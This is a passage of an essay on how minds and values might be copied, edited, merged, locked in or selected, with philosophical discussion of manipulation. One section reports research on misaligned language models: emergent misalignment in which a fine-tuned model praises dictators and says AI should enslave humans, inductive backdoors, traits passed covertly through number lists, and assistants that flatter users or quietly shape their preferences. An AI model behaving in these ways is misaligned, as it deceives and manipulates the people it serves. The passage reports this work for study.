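| 25 | 33,554,432 | 97% | 2.9 |

The edited copies become a majority within five months, though none of the original million has changed its mind or died. After another 13 weeks of doubling, there would be more copies than there are humans alive today. Cohort replacement among humans would take decades to produce such a majority.

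The number of computers would limit the growth, because every copy needs one to run on. If that number were fixed, edited copies could spread only by displacing others. If they were slightly better workers, so that the ratio of edited to unedited emulations rose by 10 percent a month, they would go from one in a million to half of all emulations in about twelve years. That is still much faster than natural selection works on humans.

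An employer who copies an emulated mind because it is good at contract law also copies all its values, even if he doesn't care whether it is obedient.

### Groups of copies with one aim

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman argues that competition would favour groups of emulations whose members were willing to die for shared aims. He calls such a group, whose members could be copies of one person, a superorganism.

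An employer could save an emulation when it was most alert, start a copy for each short task and delete that copy an hour later, so no worker would ever be tired or bored. Shulman thinks this might multiply output several times over for short tasks. An emulation that cared mainly about its own survival would try to escape, but a member of a superorganism would accept deletion because another copy would carry on.

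Some people might accept deletion even if their minds weren't edited. In a survey of philosophers that Shulman cites, more than a third thought that a person would survive if a machine destroyed their body and built an exact replica elsewhere. For people who hold this view, deletion might be no worse than forgetting an evening. Others might value a cause more than their own survival, as some soldiers do. An emulation that expected to be copied would also have reason to encourage such attitudes. If A is about to become B and C, and cares equally about both, A will want B and C to care equally about each other.

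Once copies are cheap, owners keep making more until wages fall to the cost of running the hardware. Even a modest advantage would then let superorganisms outbid other emulations for computers, and the others could not afford the hardware they need to run. Governments might forbid superorganisms, but Shulman expects that a country that allowed them would grow faster, and perhaps become strong enough to impose its values on other countries. He also thinks a superorganism would take risks in war that no human population would, because it could lose 90 percent of its members destroying an enemy and then replace them by copying the survivors.

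This has two opposite effects on values. Drift could stop altogether inside a superorganism. Copies that worked for years would have different experiences and come to want different things, but the group could replace each one with a fresh copy of the saved original before that happened. In the simple model of drift, this would reduce random shocks to almost nothing without relying on human nature.

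Competition between superorganisms could change values a great deal. If some alteration made workers more productive but also stranger, a group that refused it might go bankrupt. Shulman warns that the result could be a population with "quite inhuman values". He suggests choosing and testing the earliest emulations very carefully, since later ones would descend from them. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Anna Salamon also doubts that a world of emulations would be stable.

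### Would they stay recognisably human?

In *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about a society of emulations, Hanson agrees with Shulman about the economics. He expects owners to train an emulation for a job and copy it a million times, and thinks the world economy might double every few weeks. But he expects emulations to keep a recognisably human psychology. They would fall in love, gossip, resent their bosses and want respect.

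Hanson's main reason is that brains are hard to improve. He compares them to large old computer programs, whose parts have come to depend on one another so much that most changes break something. Engineers might find a few useful adjustments by trial and error, but he does not expect them to redesign a mind. Trial and error could go as far as it does in the example of the engineer with 30,000 copies only if at least one edit in 10,000 works. If only one in a trillion worked, Hanson would be right for a long time.

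The economist Bryan Caplan, reviewing Hanson's book for Econlib (2016), thinks Hanson exaggerates even how much people have changed so far. Caplan sees "a largely constant human nature" and finds Shakespeare's characters at least as credible as those in modern novels. This supports the view that emulations would start out familiar, but it is weaker evidence about how they would end up, because Shakespeare's audience had ordinary brains and childhoods, and readers have kept the plays that still make sense to them.

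Selection could make a society of emulations quite unlike any that humans have had, even if nobody edited anyone and each member was fully human. Hanson expects most emulations to be copies of a few hundred exceptionally good workers. If employers picked the best 300 of 8 billion people, and ability followed a normal distribution, those 300 would average about 5.5 standard deviations above the mean. Any value that correlated at 0.2 with ability would then average about 0.2 × 5.5, or 1.1, standard deviations above the human mean. Hanson himself expects the society to resemble farming societies, with members who are more disciplined and religious than people in rich countries are now.

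In his Overcoming Bias post *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson treats Shulman's paper as support for an idea he has long disputed, that a single powerful mind will soon rule the world. He generally thinks large groups struggle to coordinate. Copies with the same values would still know different things and could disagree about what to do. But Shulman's argument depends only on copies agreeing enough to be better workers than their rivals.

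The two forecasts also cover different periods. Hanson describes an early era that might last a calendar year or two, though fast emulations could experience it as centuries, and he makes no claim about what comes next. Shulman is more concerned with what competition would eventually produce. Emulations could start out recognisably human but no longer be so within a decade.

### Joining two minds

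A merged mind is two or more minds joined closely enough to share thoughts, memories or motives. *Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012) uses the human brain as a model, because the brain's two halves, connected by 200 to 250 million nerve fibres, already work as one mind. When surgeons cut these fibres to treat epilepsy, the halves can behave like separate minds. *When Two Become One* (Zohny and Savulescu, 2024) describes a case in which researchers questioned each half of a boy's brain about his future. One half wanted to be a racing driver and the other a draftsman.

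Joining two people would mean doing the reverse. Sotala and Valpola estimate that it would take at least millions of connections, and they consider three routes:

- Surgeons could wire two brains together directly, which would probably produce a single stream of attention.
- Each person could first grow used to an exocortex, an artificial extension of the brain, and the two devices could then exchange signals. The brain would have to learn what the signals meant, which might take months or years.
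- Engineers could emulate both brains on one computer and add connections between them in software.

The neurologist Mijail Serruya (2026), in *From a surgeon's stroke to a third hemisphere*, objects to treating the remaining hardware problem for implants as one of scaling up. He argues that more channels do not change how a brain computes, just as extra sockets do not make a computer faster. His proposal to connect damaged brains to outside tissue or circuits is also untested.

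Nobody knows what would happen to the values of two minds that were merged. The simplest possibility is that they would average out. Something similar works for language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. In *Model Soups* (2022), Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues averaged the connection strengths of several AI models that had all started as the same trained model, and often got a better one. Two copies of one emulation might combine in this way, but two unrelated people's brains would not, because their individual connections don't correspond to each other.

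Sotala and Valpola expect merging to be more like an alliance, in which the merged mind keeps both sets of aims. A mind that wanted to protect Finland's economy might join one that wanted to protect Sweden's, since it is easy to do both and neither could betray the other afterwards. Merging could also produce new aims that neither mind had foreseen, or expose a disagreement. Two communists might merge, think harder about communism, discover that one was a Leninist and the other a Maoist, and want to separate.

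One mind might also dominate the other in a merger. Zohny and Savulescu worry that one partner could be "locked out" of deciding what the pair says and does, and that outsiders would find this hard to detect. A person could leave instructions to end the merger if it changed her core values, but the merged mind might no longer want anyone to follow them.

These outcomes would affect a society's values differently. If everyone merged with a random partner and each pair averaged its values, the society's average would stay the same and the spread would shrink by about 30 percent. If the partner who cared more about power always took over, the average importance of power would rise by 0.56 standard deviations after one round and by about 3.2 after ten, when each mind would contain 1,024 people. Sotala and Valpola add that minds with open-ended aims, such as making as many copies of themselves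 as possible, would have an advantage over minds with a narrow aim, such as protecting one landmark.

Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins joined at the head, are one natural case of linked brains, with a bridge of tissue between them. According to Zohny and Savulescu, each can report what the other's eyes see, and Krista reacts when Tatiana eats something that Krista dislikes. The twins seem to share the sensation of taste but not the same likes and dislikes, so a strong connection between brains evidently need not give two people the same preferences.

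### What has passed between human brains so far

Artificial links between brains have carried very little information. *A Direct Brain-to-Brain Interface in Humans* (Rao, Stocco and colleagues, 2014) reports the first experiment on humans, in which the researchers detected when one person imagined a movement and used a magnetic pulse to make another person's hand carry it out in a computer game.

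*BrainNet* (Jiang, Stocco and colleagues, 2019) connected three people at a time to play a game like Tetris. Two senders could see how a falling block had to fit into the row below, but the receiver, who had to decide whether to turn the block, could not see the row. Each sender told the receiver whether to turn it by looking at one of two lights that flickered at different speeds, and electrodes on the sender's scalp picked up which one. A magnetic pulse to the back of the receiver's head then made the receiver see a flash of light for yes, or nothing for no.

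The five groups got 13 of 16 blocks right on average, compared with the 8 expected from guessing. The researchers deliberately corrupted one sender's answers in 10 of the 16 trials, and receivers learned to rely on the other sender.

Every message in *BrainNet* was a single yes or no, which can carry at most one bit. Because of errors, the reliable sender's messages carried about 0.34 bits each and the unreliable sender's about 0.05. The reliable sender sent two messages per block, or 32 in a whole game, for a total of roughly 11 bits. That is about as much information as two random letters of the alphabet. For safety, the researchers also left eight seconds between pulses.

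The messages also carried little content. The senders transmitted only which light they were looking at, not a thought about the block, and the receiver had to know beforehand what a flash meant. More recent work has gone further with animals. *High‐Precision, Low‐Threshold Neuromodulation With Ultraflexible Electrode Arrays for Brain‐to‐Brain Interfaces* describes one person steering two mice with eight commands. None of these systems has carried a preference from one brain to another.

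### Minds that engineers already edit

Language models are the only systems resembling minds whose traits people already edit directly. Inside such a model, text passes through many layers as long lists of numbers called activations. For *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues looked for patterns in these numbers that correspond to traits such as malice, flattery and a tendency to make things up. They told a model to show a trait, then told it to do the opposite, and subtracted one set of average activations from the other:

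v = average with the trait − average without it.

Adding a multiple of the trait vector v to the model's activations while it was writing made it more malicious or more flattering, and subtracting the vector had the reverse effect. The researchers needed only a description of the trait and some automatically written prompts, and did not have to know how the rest of the model worked. This weakens the hope that the complexity of minds will protect them from editing.

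Subtracting a trait after training tended to make the models do worse on general tests. Oddly, adding the unwanted trait while training on bad examples and then removing it worked better, apparently because fitting the examples then changed the model less.

Training can also alter far more than the trainer intends. For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The examples contained nothing about ethics, but when asked about other subjects, the model sometimes praised dictators or said that AI should enslave humans. It answered about a fifth of a selected set of questions this way, while the original model almost never did. The effect disappeared when the examples made clear that the user wanted flawed code for a class on security. The group's 2026 paper in *Nature* reports a rate of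 about half for a more capable model.

Harmless training can also have strange effects. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained a model to use outdated names for birds. In other conversations, the model then behaved as if it were the nineteenth century, and named the telegraph as a recent invention.

A likely explanation is that language models learn about many kinds of people from what those people write, and that narrow training can push a model towards a whole character. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that an internal pattern associated with unpleasant characters became more active after such training. Training on a few hundred good examples undid most of the damage.

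Researchers have also used activations to prevent drift. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), by Christina Lu and colleagues, identifies a direction in the activations that separates a model's usual helpful character from the other characters it can play. Long emotional conversations tended to move models away from their usual character. Keeping the activations within their normal range made models less likely to give harmful answers, with little loss of ability. This range acts as a crude artificial resting point chosen by engineers.

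Testing might miss some of what an edit changes. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues told one model to love owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a second model on the numbers alone. The second model then named the owl as its favourite animal about 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent. This happened only when the two models had started out the same or nearly so, as copies of an emulation would.

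### How far the comparison goes

An engineer could read and change every number in an emulation, run it repeatedly and restore an earlier version, as with a language model. But an emulation would inherit a person's values, which grow out of hunger, pain, attachment and decades with the same body and family. A language model learns mostly by predicting text and can play a saint or a murderer on request, so pushing it towards another character may be much easier than making an emulated person care about different things.

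It is also unclear whether these experiments changed any values, because most of them measured answers to questions. Someone who values power pursues it at work and at home, whether or not anyone asks about it, but a model that praises a dictator in one conversation may condemn him in the next.

The broad side effects might not carry over to human brains either. People can learn to pick locks without becoming burglars, perhaps because they know why they are learning. But models trained on flawed code also changed little in other ways when the code was presented as material for a security class, so people and models may differ less than the lock-picking example suggests. Testing this would require making a narrow edit to a brain emulation and checking what else changed.

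## Who would use these means, and would values drift or be fixed in place?

A crude method of changing minds may still attract users who badly want its main effect, even if it has many side effects. Rulers, firms, movements, parents and individuals all have reasons to change what people care about, but their goals differ and different methods would suit them.

### Who gains from changing values?

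Rulers would gain obedience without having to enforce it. In 1989 the East German secret police had about 91,000 staff and some 180,000 informers, together about one person in sixty, and the regime still collapsed. William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, argues in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that a future dictator could avoid the expense of such policing by designing a population that sincerely supported him. Until that becomes possible, rulers' best option is schools, because schools reach nearly everyone at an age when values still change easily.

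Firms mostly want people to buy and to work, and have little interest in their values for their own sake, but customers whose tastes never change are easier to serve. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, warn that AI agents may acquire a hidden incentive to make their users' preferences more predictable. Employers would also gain from workers who loved their jobs, and some might offer a pill that had this effect. A firm's easiest tool is an assistant that its customers already consult every day.

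Movements want to keep their members. Besides using persuasion tools that answer every doubt, they might ask members to edit their own minds to prove their loyalty. MacAskill imagines a religious zealot who makes himself unable to doubt his faith, and a party member who makes his support irrevocable. An irreversible edit is better evidence of loyalty than an oath, so once a few members had accepted one, those who refused would look suspicious. MacAskill also expects milder pressure of this kind in ordinary communities, such as pressure to adopt an unshakeable disgust at views the community condemns.

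Parents want their children to flourish, and often want them to share their faith or politics. They can already choose schools and, to a limited extent, embryos. Bryan Caplan argues in *Genetic Engineering Is Reproductive Freedom* that genetic engineering would support totalitarianism if governments controlled it but would be a great opportunity for parents. Millions of families would probably choose more varied children than one government would. But if competitive people got the best jobs, each family would have a reason to choose a slightly more competitive child, even if most parents wished that nobody did.

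Individuals might change themselves to lose a craving, tolerate a dull job or fit in with their friends. Drugs suit them best, because they can usually stop taking a drug they dislike.

### Gandhi and the pill

Suppose someone offered Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Yudkowsky uses this example to show why an agent normally resists changes to its basic aims. Gandhi would refuse, because he does not want people to die and can foresee that he would kill them after taking the pill. It would not help to promise him that he would enjoy it and feel no regret. He judges both futures by the aims he has now, so he accepts an edit only if

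U₀(future with the edit) > U₀(future without it),

where U₀ measures how well a future serves his present aims. Tomasik, in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, quotes a similar example from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, about an agent that loves books. If an arsonist altered it to enjoy burning them, it would destroy what it now wants to protect, so it has a strong reason to guard its aims.

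This reasoning applies best to an agent with clear and consistent aims, which people often lack. As Tomasik notes, a brain is a collection of competing impulses that grow stronger and weaker over time. A smoker may wish she did not crave cigarettes and would happily take a pill that removed the craving. People also resist only those edits to their values that they recognise. Someone who takes an antidepressant to feel better is not thinking about whether it will make her more reluctant to harm others.

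Small edits are also a danger. In *Schelling Fences on Slippery Slopes* (2012), Scott Alexander imagines offering Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him only slightly more willing to kill. Gandhi might accept because he could do so much good with the money, but he would then be a little less reluctant to take the next pill.

A person can accept a series of small, rewarded edits to her values that add up to a change she would have refused at the start. Suppose her dislike of an edit equals the square of its size, because values close to her own hardly bother her and very different ones appal her. An edit of size 1 causes 1 unit of dislike and brings a reward worth 2, so she accepts. She judges the next edit from her new position, so she accepts the same offer again. After ten such edits in the same direction, she has moved 10 units and collected rewards worth 20. If someone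 had offered her the whole change at the start for the same total reward, her dislike would have been 100 and she would have refused.

A person offered edits to her mind could protect herself by deciding in advance how far to go, as long as no edit weakened her commitment to that limit. But she would have to expect a series of offers, and people can rarely tell how many more changes a fashion will bring.

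### Drift: a target that moves

Roger Dearnaley, who writes about AI safety, worries that a whole society could change itself in this way. Many researchers hope to build very capable AI that learns what humans want and helps them get it. Dearnaley objects that human wants would then no longer be fixed, because the same AI could develop implants and genetic engineering that alter them. He compares this to a car that steers by a weather vane mounted on its front. The car's movement turns the vane, which turns the car again.

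Dearnaley expects people to begin with changes most of them would welcome, such as removing sociopathy, prejudice or the appetite for war. Their descendants, lacking those traits, might then want to remove something the first generation had treasured. A majority could approve of every step after careful thought, even though the people who took the first step would have rejected the result. He puts the chance that this process will make humanity lose everything it now values at roughly 50 percent, a personal estimate rather than the result of a model.

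Technology matters to his argument because upbringing can change people only so far, but genetic changes can accumulate and have no built-in tendency to reverse. In the simple model of drift, each edit would move the resting point to which values tend to return.

One remedy would be to make the AI serve the values people held just before it was built. Dearnaley thinks this would give one generation's prejudices permanent authority. It would also leave the AI with poor guidance about emulations or redesigned children, since nobody in that generation would have any experience of them. Averaging people's values over a longer period would only slow the drift.

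Some readers replied that a sufficiently capable AI would foresee the problem and not simply follow each generation's latest wishes. One suggested that it could cure diseases, prevent anyone from building another such AI and then switch itself off. Their reply is reasonable if the AI's makers had told it to care about what earlier people would think, but an AI told to serve whoever was alive would have no reason to prefer the first generation's values to the tenth's. The reader who suggested the switch-off also argued that new facts can change people's means but not their ultimate aims. Even if this is true, mind-editing can change aims without teaching anyone a fact.

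### Lock-in: copies, checks and loyal officials

A group that feared such drift, or simply wanted to keep power, might try to fix its values permanently. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make this technically feasible. The paper defines AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. Written constitutions leave gaps that later judges fill with their own opinions. With AGI, a regime could store a whole mind that held the regime's values, and future officials could ask that mind about cases nobody had foreseen.

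Computers could preserve such a mind almost perfectly by comparing copies and repairing any that differed. Suppose each copy of a rule has a 1 percent chance of going bad in a year, independently of the others. Once a year, a program compares eleven copies and restores the majority version. The repair can fail only if at least six copies go bad in the same year, which has a probability of about 4 in 10 billion. Over a million years, the chance of a failure is less than 1 in 2,000.

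The regime would also need officials who acted on those values. Soldiers and civil servants have their own wishes and can refuse orders, whereas engineers could test AI officials in thousands of simulated crises before giving them power. The AI officials' aims might still change as they learned. For important decisions, Finnveden and colleagues suggest starting a fresh copy of the original mind, which has had no chance to drift, and telling it only what it needs to know.

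The institution could also ask many AIs with slightly different experiences and follow the majority. If each independently had a 10 percent chance of having drifted, a majority of eleven would be wrong about 3 times in 10,000. Voting would not help if one discovery changed them all in the same direction. A very cautious regime might therefore forbid its AIs to think about certain questions, even if that ended progress in philosophy.

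Fixing values in place might be feasible, but Finnveden and colleagues accept that perhaps hardly anyone would build an institution that they could never change. Their argument also requires engineers to solve the alignment problem, so that AGI pursues the aims they intend. Even then, AI that kept redesigning itself could lose its original aims. If each redesign had a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting them, the chance of corruption over a million redesigns would be 63 percent. Tomasik doubts that AI systems could easily prove each redesign safe, especially if competition pushed them to improve quickly.

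### MacAskill's case for lasting effects

MacAskill thinks it fairly likely that events this century will shape values for about as long as civilisation lasts, even if those events could easily have gone another way. He calls this persistent path-dependence. It could happen without a dictator. If people stopped ageing, those in power at the time could stay in power and keep the same opinions. If parents could choose their children's moral views, they might pass on the views of their own time so exactly that no new generation ever challenged them.

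Power would strengthen these effects. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the government, police and army with copies of himself. Without outside interference, such a regime might never have ended.

A ruler would not need all the technology at the start. Someone who was secure for ten years could use them to become secure for another twenty, and then for forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose a ruler has a 10 percent chance of losing power in the first period, and the risk halves in each later one. The chance of never losing power is

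0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × … ≈ 0.81.

If the risk instead stayed at 10 percent per decade, the regime would have only about a 0.5 percent chance of lasting five centuries. Whether a regime is permanent therefore depends less on how secure it is at first than on whether its risks keep falling.

Many rulers would probably try to use these means. Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect, in 1209, and by 1350 they had disappeared from Europe. Keeping power helps a group protect whatever it values, so even people with generous values might think it reckless to leave the future open to fascists.

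### Would evolution undo a tyranny?

No totalitarian regime has yet lasted even a century. In passages that *What the Future Holds* reprints, Caplan argues that this is because such regimes depend on finding committed successors. Khrushchev, for example, loosened the system he inherited from Stalin. A regime could keep its future leaders faithful by isolating them from the outside world, but it would then fall dangerously behind its freer rivals. Caplan therefore fears technology that solves the succession problem, and a world government that would leave no rivals. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, he also thinks that better surveillance, control of behaviour and longer lives for leaders could make such regimes more stable.

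In a passage reprinted by Econlib (2008), Caplan gives a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and then last a thousand years or more. *Stable totalitarianism* points out that this would take several unlikely steps, since a regime would first have to dominate much of the world and then make its rule secure.

Geoffrey Miller doubts that a tyranny over any reproducing species could be permanent. Over thousands of generations, he argues, natural selection would spread traits that help people resist or evade their rulers. A ruthless dictator's children would also tend to be less ruthless than he is. If he is 3 standard deviations more ruthless than average, his wife is average, and ruthlessness has a heritability of 0.4, their child's expected ruthlessness is only 0.6 standard deviations above average (0.4 times the parents' average of 1.5).

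But resistance spreads only if rebels leave more children than obedient people do. A regime that killed rebels while they were young would favour obedience instead, even without new technology. It could also require parents to select embryos for docility. In an earlier example, natural selection raised resistance to a harmful custom by 0.04 standard deviations per generation, while choosing the best of ten embryos shifted a trait by 0.22. If a genetic score for docility worked as well, the regime could cancel natural selection for resistance by requiring embryo selection for about a fifth of births.

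Miller asks why rulers who could automate everything would bother to keep docile subjects. This is a fair question, but if they had no reason to keep subjects, the result would probably be human extinction rather than freedom. He also argues that an AI ruler with fixed aims would become brittle and lose to subjects who kept adapting, while one that changed its aims would not be a permanent tyrant. But a ruler can change its methods without changing its aims, just as a chess program's play can improve while its goal remains checkmate.

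Miller's argument is therefore strongest against human dynasties that do not interfere with reproduction. It is much weaker against an institution run by AI, which could invent new methods of control far faster than human biology evolves.

### Assistants with old preferences

Values could also stay in place without anyone planning it. Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, model people whose AI assistants learn their values from past behaviour and then influence them. In the simplest version, V is a person's values, M is the assistant's picture of them, and E is the values that would suit her present circumstances:

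dV/dt = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

dM/dt = λ(V − M)

Here α is how strongly the assistant draws her towards its picture, w is how quickly she adapts to her circumstances, and λ is how quickly the assistant updates. If circumstances change at a steady rate, her values end up behind them by

(1/w) × (1 + α/λ)

steps of time. With w at 0.05, a person without an assistant lags by 20 steps. At the researchers' default settings, where α and λ are both 0.1, she lags by 40. If the assistant updates ten times more slowly, she lags by 220.

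If circumstances changed once and then stayed the same, an assistant that never updated could permanently keep her values from reaching the new optimum. They would move only w/(α + w) of the way there, which is a third of the way at the default influence.

In one simulation, people whose assistants strongly influenced them stayed badly adapted after a sudden change in circumstances. They kept using the assistants because each person still agreed with her own, though both were out of date. Flattery by the assistants would make this worse by hiding any disagreement.

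Nobody has tested the model on real users, and it treats adapting to circumstances as beneficial. But in a society that had begun to reward cruelty, an assistant that kept people close to their old values might do them good. It would preserve whatever they had valued recently, whether or not those values came from human nature.

### Selection: values that nobody chose

If rivals compete hard enough, none of them may be able to live by the values they would choose. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi calls the result an evolutionary future, in which competition produces a world that almost nobody would have chosen. He gives the example of farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but the same land could support more of them, so they tended to win fights over territory.

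Editing and copying minds could speed up this process. Digital workers might come to love their work more or fear failure more, because employers preferred the versions that did. Assadi mentions an extreme possibility, raised by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that digital minds might lose consciousness altogether because it does not help them compete.

Assadi argues that humanity is unlikely to avoid an evolutionary future without a world government, strong coordination between states, or a lasting advantage for defenders over attackers. A world government could ban edits that nobody wanted but that made workers more productive. It would have to last, though, because even a million years is a small part of the time Earth could support life.

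Coordination can work without a central authority. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them, moved along one spot each day and policed the system themselves. States might likewise agree not to run certain edited minds and build machines together to enforce the treaty, if they could trust the machines, which may be difficult. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest had to write software that would appear to check honestly whether a country was dismantling real nuclear warheads but would secretly let it cheat. The winner altered how much data the program examined, so that an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a warhead.

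A strong defence would let a group ignore its competitors. Some Andaman Islanders in the Indian Ocean kept their foraging way of life because, for most of history, farming peoples could not reach them. The distances between stars might protect future settlements in a similar way.

To estimate the risk, Assadi multiplies the probabilities that each safeguard will be missing:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither).

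This assumes that competition would certainly prevail without any of the safeguards, and that neither extinction nor an AI takeover happens first. If someone thinks each safeguard is 60 percent likely to fail once the earlier ones have failed, the risk is at least 22 percent. To get this minimum below 5 percent with three equal probabilities, they would have to think each safeguard at least 63 percent likely to succeed once the earlier ones had failed. Assadi does not defend any particular figures.

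Patient competitors might escape competitive pressure by copying whatever strategy wins and pursuing their own values later. But they would have to make sure their copies and successors kept those values, and the checks would take time and money. A rival that cared only about having many successors, regardless of what those successors valued, could skip the checks and expand faster.

### Which outcome is most likely?

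The outcome depends mainly on who controls the means of changing values and how hard they have to compete.

| Outcome | Conditions that favour it | What happens to the pull of human nature |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | Editing is cheap, many people choose for themselves, and competition is weak | It lasts only as long as people leave it unedited |
| Lock-in | One power dominates or treaties are enforceable, AI reliably pursues its makers' aims, and rulers solve succession | Those in control can keep it or remove it |
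| Selection | Minds are easy to copy, rivals have no binding agreement, and attack is easier than defence | It survives where it helps competitors or costs them little |

A measure that prevents one outcome can make another more likely. A world government could end harmful competition between states, but it is also the political change that Caplan fears most. A strong defence would protect a peaceful community and a tyrant equally well against rivals.

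A society's values could also drift for a time and then become fixed. Tomasik compares them to a golf ball that rolls around a course until it happens to fall into a hole. If a drifting society had a 1 percent chance of permanent lock-in each century, it would be more likely than not to lock in within 7,000 years. The values it kept might have little in common with those of people today.

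## When is a change of values an improvement, and when is it manipulation?

A society could be content with locked-in values that people today would hate, so contentment is a poor sign that a change was good. Reflective endorsement, meaning approval after informed and careful thought, seems a better test, but it can also fail. If an engineer edits someone to value obedience and to approve of the edit, that person will keep approving however long they think about it, even if they are honest and well informed.

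The same problem arises without any editing. Carlsmith points out that nearly everyone is glad the process that shaped them didn't produce someone with different values. If the future were filled with beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, they too would be glad that nobody had steered history towards kinder beings.

### Contented servants

Imagine a country where a few families own everything and everyone else serves them. In one version, the families run schools that teach servants' children that service is honourable and equality leads to bloodshed. In the other, the families give every adult servant a brain implant, of a kind nobody can make today, and within a week those who resented their work find it deeply satisfying. In both versions, the servants think carefully about their lives and approve of them.

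There are three obvious ways to repair the endorsement test, and they do not treat the two versions alike:

| Judge the change by | Schooling of children | Implants in adults |
|---|---|---|
| The later self (the original test) | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| The earlier self | No clear answer | Wrong |
| The process | Wrong if the schools hide other views and punish doubt | Wrong |
| An independent moral standard | Wrong if servitude is bad | Wrong if servitude is bad |

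The adults would have refused the implant beforehand, but the children had no earlier values by which to judge it. Carlsmith's *On the abolition of man* describes a young child as somewhere between a lump of clay and a fully formed agent, with no settled outlook from which to accept or reject what adults teach her. Rulers could therefore avoid such a refusal by fitting the implant at birth.

Judging by the process avoids that loophole. Carlsmith mentions that it matters whether people consent, whether they understand what they are getting into, whether they can refuse, and how the influence reaches them. But toddlers can't give informed consent to being taught to share. Every upbringing shapes children before they can weigh arguments, so a school has to be judged by something else, such as whether it prepares pupils to question it later. A fair process can also end in something like servitude.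 An adult who joins a strict monastery after hearing every objection has not been manipulated.

The servants' situation can be bad by an independent standard even if they love it. That standard is hard to know, because the ruling families will claim to know it too. Having a standard also does not settle which methods of changing people's values are allowed. Carlsmith argues that even if there were objectively true values, that would not entitle anyone to force them into other people's brains.

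A change of values can be both an improvement and manipulation, because the first depends on what values people end up with and the second on how they got them. Carlsmith imagines a Nazi who is about to kill five children, and a bystander whose only weapon is a dart containing a drug that would permanently make the Nazi kind. The Nazi would not consent even after reflection. Carlsmith thinks the bystander may fire, and that the dart would be preferable to a bullet. The defence of the children justifies this, so nobody may fire the same dart at a woman who peacefully stacks boxes of paperclips in her garden, however odd her values are.

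### Lewis and the Conditioners

The writer C. S. Lewis argued against controlling the values of later generations in *The Abolition of Man* (1943). He believed that the great religious and philosophical traditions all recognise an objective morality, which he called the Tao, after the Chinese word for "way".

Lewis began by arguing that humanity's so-called power over nature is really a power that some people have over others. Those who own aeroplanes can refuse to carry the rest, or can bomb them. Through selective breeding, one generation can decide who will exist in the next and what they will be like. Normally each generation weakens its parents' power by rebelling against them. But if one generation learned to make its descendants whatever it pleased, everyone born later would be subject to it, however powerful their own machines. A small group within that generation, whom Lewis called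 the Conditioners, would make the decisions, so a few hundred people would rule billions who did not yet exist.

Lewis then asked what would guide the Conditioners. Earlier teachers thought the morality they taught applied to them as well, and Lewis compared them to old birds teaching young ones to fly. He compared the Conditioners to poultry-keepers, who shape birds for purposes the birds know nothing about. The Conditioners would know how to produce a conscience and would have to decide which kind to produce. They could not appeal to duty, because they would also be deciding whether people should go on feeling a sense of duty. They could not appeal to the survival of the species either, because they could create or remove the desire for that too.

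Lewis concluded that the Conditioners would have only their impulses left. A man can stop believing in objective right and still want to scratch an itch, because the wish never depended on that belief. Some of the Conditioners' impulses might be kind, but Lewis doubted that kindness would have much influence without a morality to support it.

### Can motives judge themselves?

Jordan (2008), in *The Invention of Man*, agrees with Lewis that people judge their motives by the motives they already have, so someone who could change all of them would have no neutral basis for deciding. But Jordan rejects both guides Lewis offers, the Tao and impulse.

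He says that Lewis gave no evidence that the Tao exists, and that cultures differ and change. This is slightly unfair, because Lewis added an appendix of similar moral sayings from many civilisations. But shared biology or the needs of group life could explain the similarities without any objective morality.

Jordan replies that the strength of a person's impulses depends on motives she already has, so the Conditioners would never really choose from outside all values. In his example, a man who likes chocolate but wishes he did not could consider why he likes it, what part it has played in his life and what would follow if he stopped, then decide based on everything he cares about. With enough knowledge of themselves and the world, people could decide about larger changes in the same way. Someone who thought benevolence essential to being human could even make himself more human by becoming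 more benevolent. Jordan admits that everything would depend on the person's initial state of mind, and that a bad change might remove the wish to reverse it.

This is a reasonable answer about people who change themselves, but it leaves out the main danger, which is the Conditioners' power over others. Jordan deliberately sets that power aside and offers only the hope that people who understand where their desire to dominate comes from will be less eager to act on it. But a ruler might understand his ambition perfectly and still decide to keep it.

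Carlsmith also thinks people can keep their values after learning that values are natural and alterable. A woman who could make herself love cruelty can refuse because she cares about what would happen to the victims. Lewis would object that she is relying on her compassion to judge whether that same compassion is worth keeping. Carlsmith replies that she is using her present compassion to judge two possible future characters, and that she can act on it now even if she could change it later, just as someone who could redefine "dog" to mean cats can still talk sensibly about dogs today.

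Carlsmith also argues that Lewis's argument proves too much. If shaping values without believing in objective morality is tyranny, then it is also tyranny for a father without that belief to teach his son about dying for his country. And even if it would be frightening if objective morality didn't exist, that isn't evidence that it does.

Carlsmith does concede to Lewis that it is hard to say how a moral argument differs from conditioning when two people disagree about their most basic aims and there is no moral truth for them to discover. He takes this difficulty seriously, but still sees a large difference in practice. He would be happy for others to try to change his mind with thought experiments, but not by adjusting the connections in his brain the way engineers adjust those in an AI when they train it.

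### Would Aristotle be glad?

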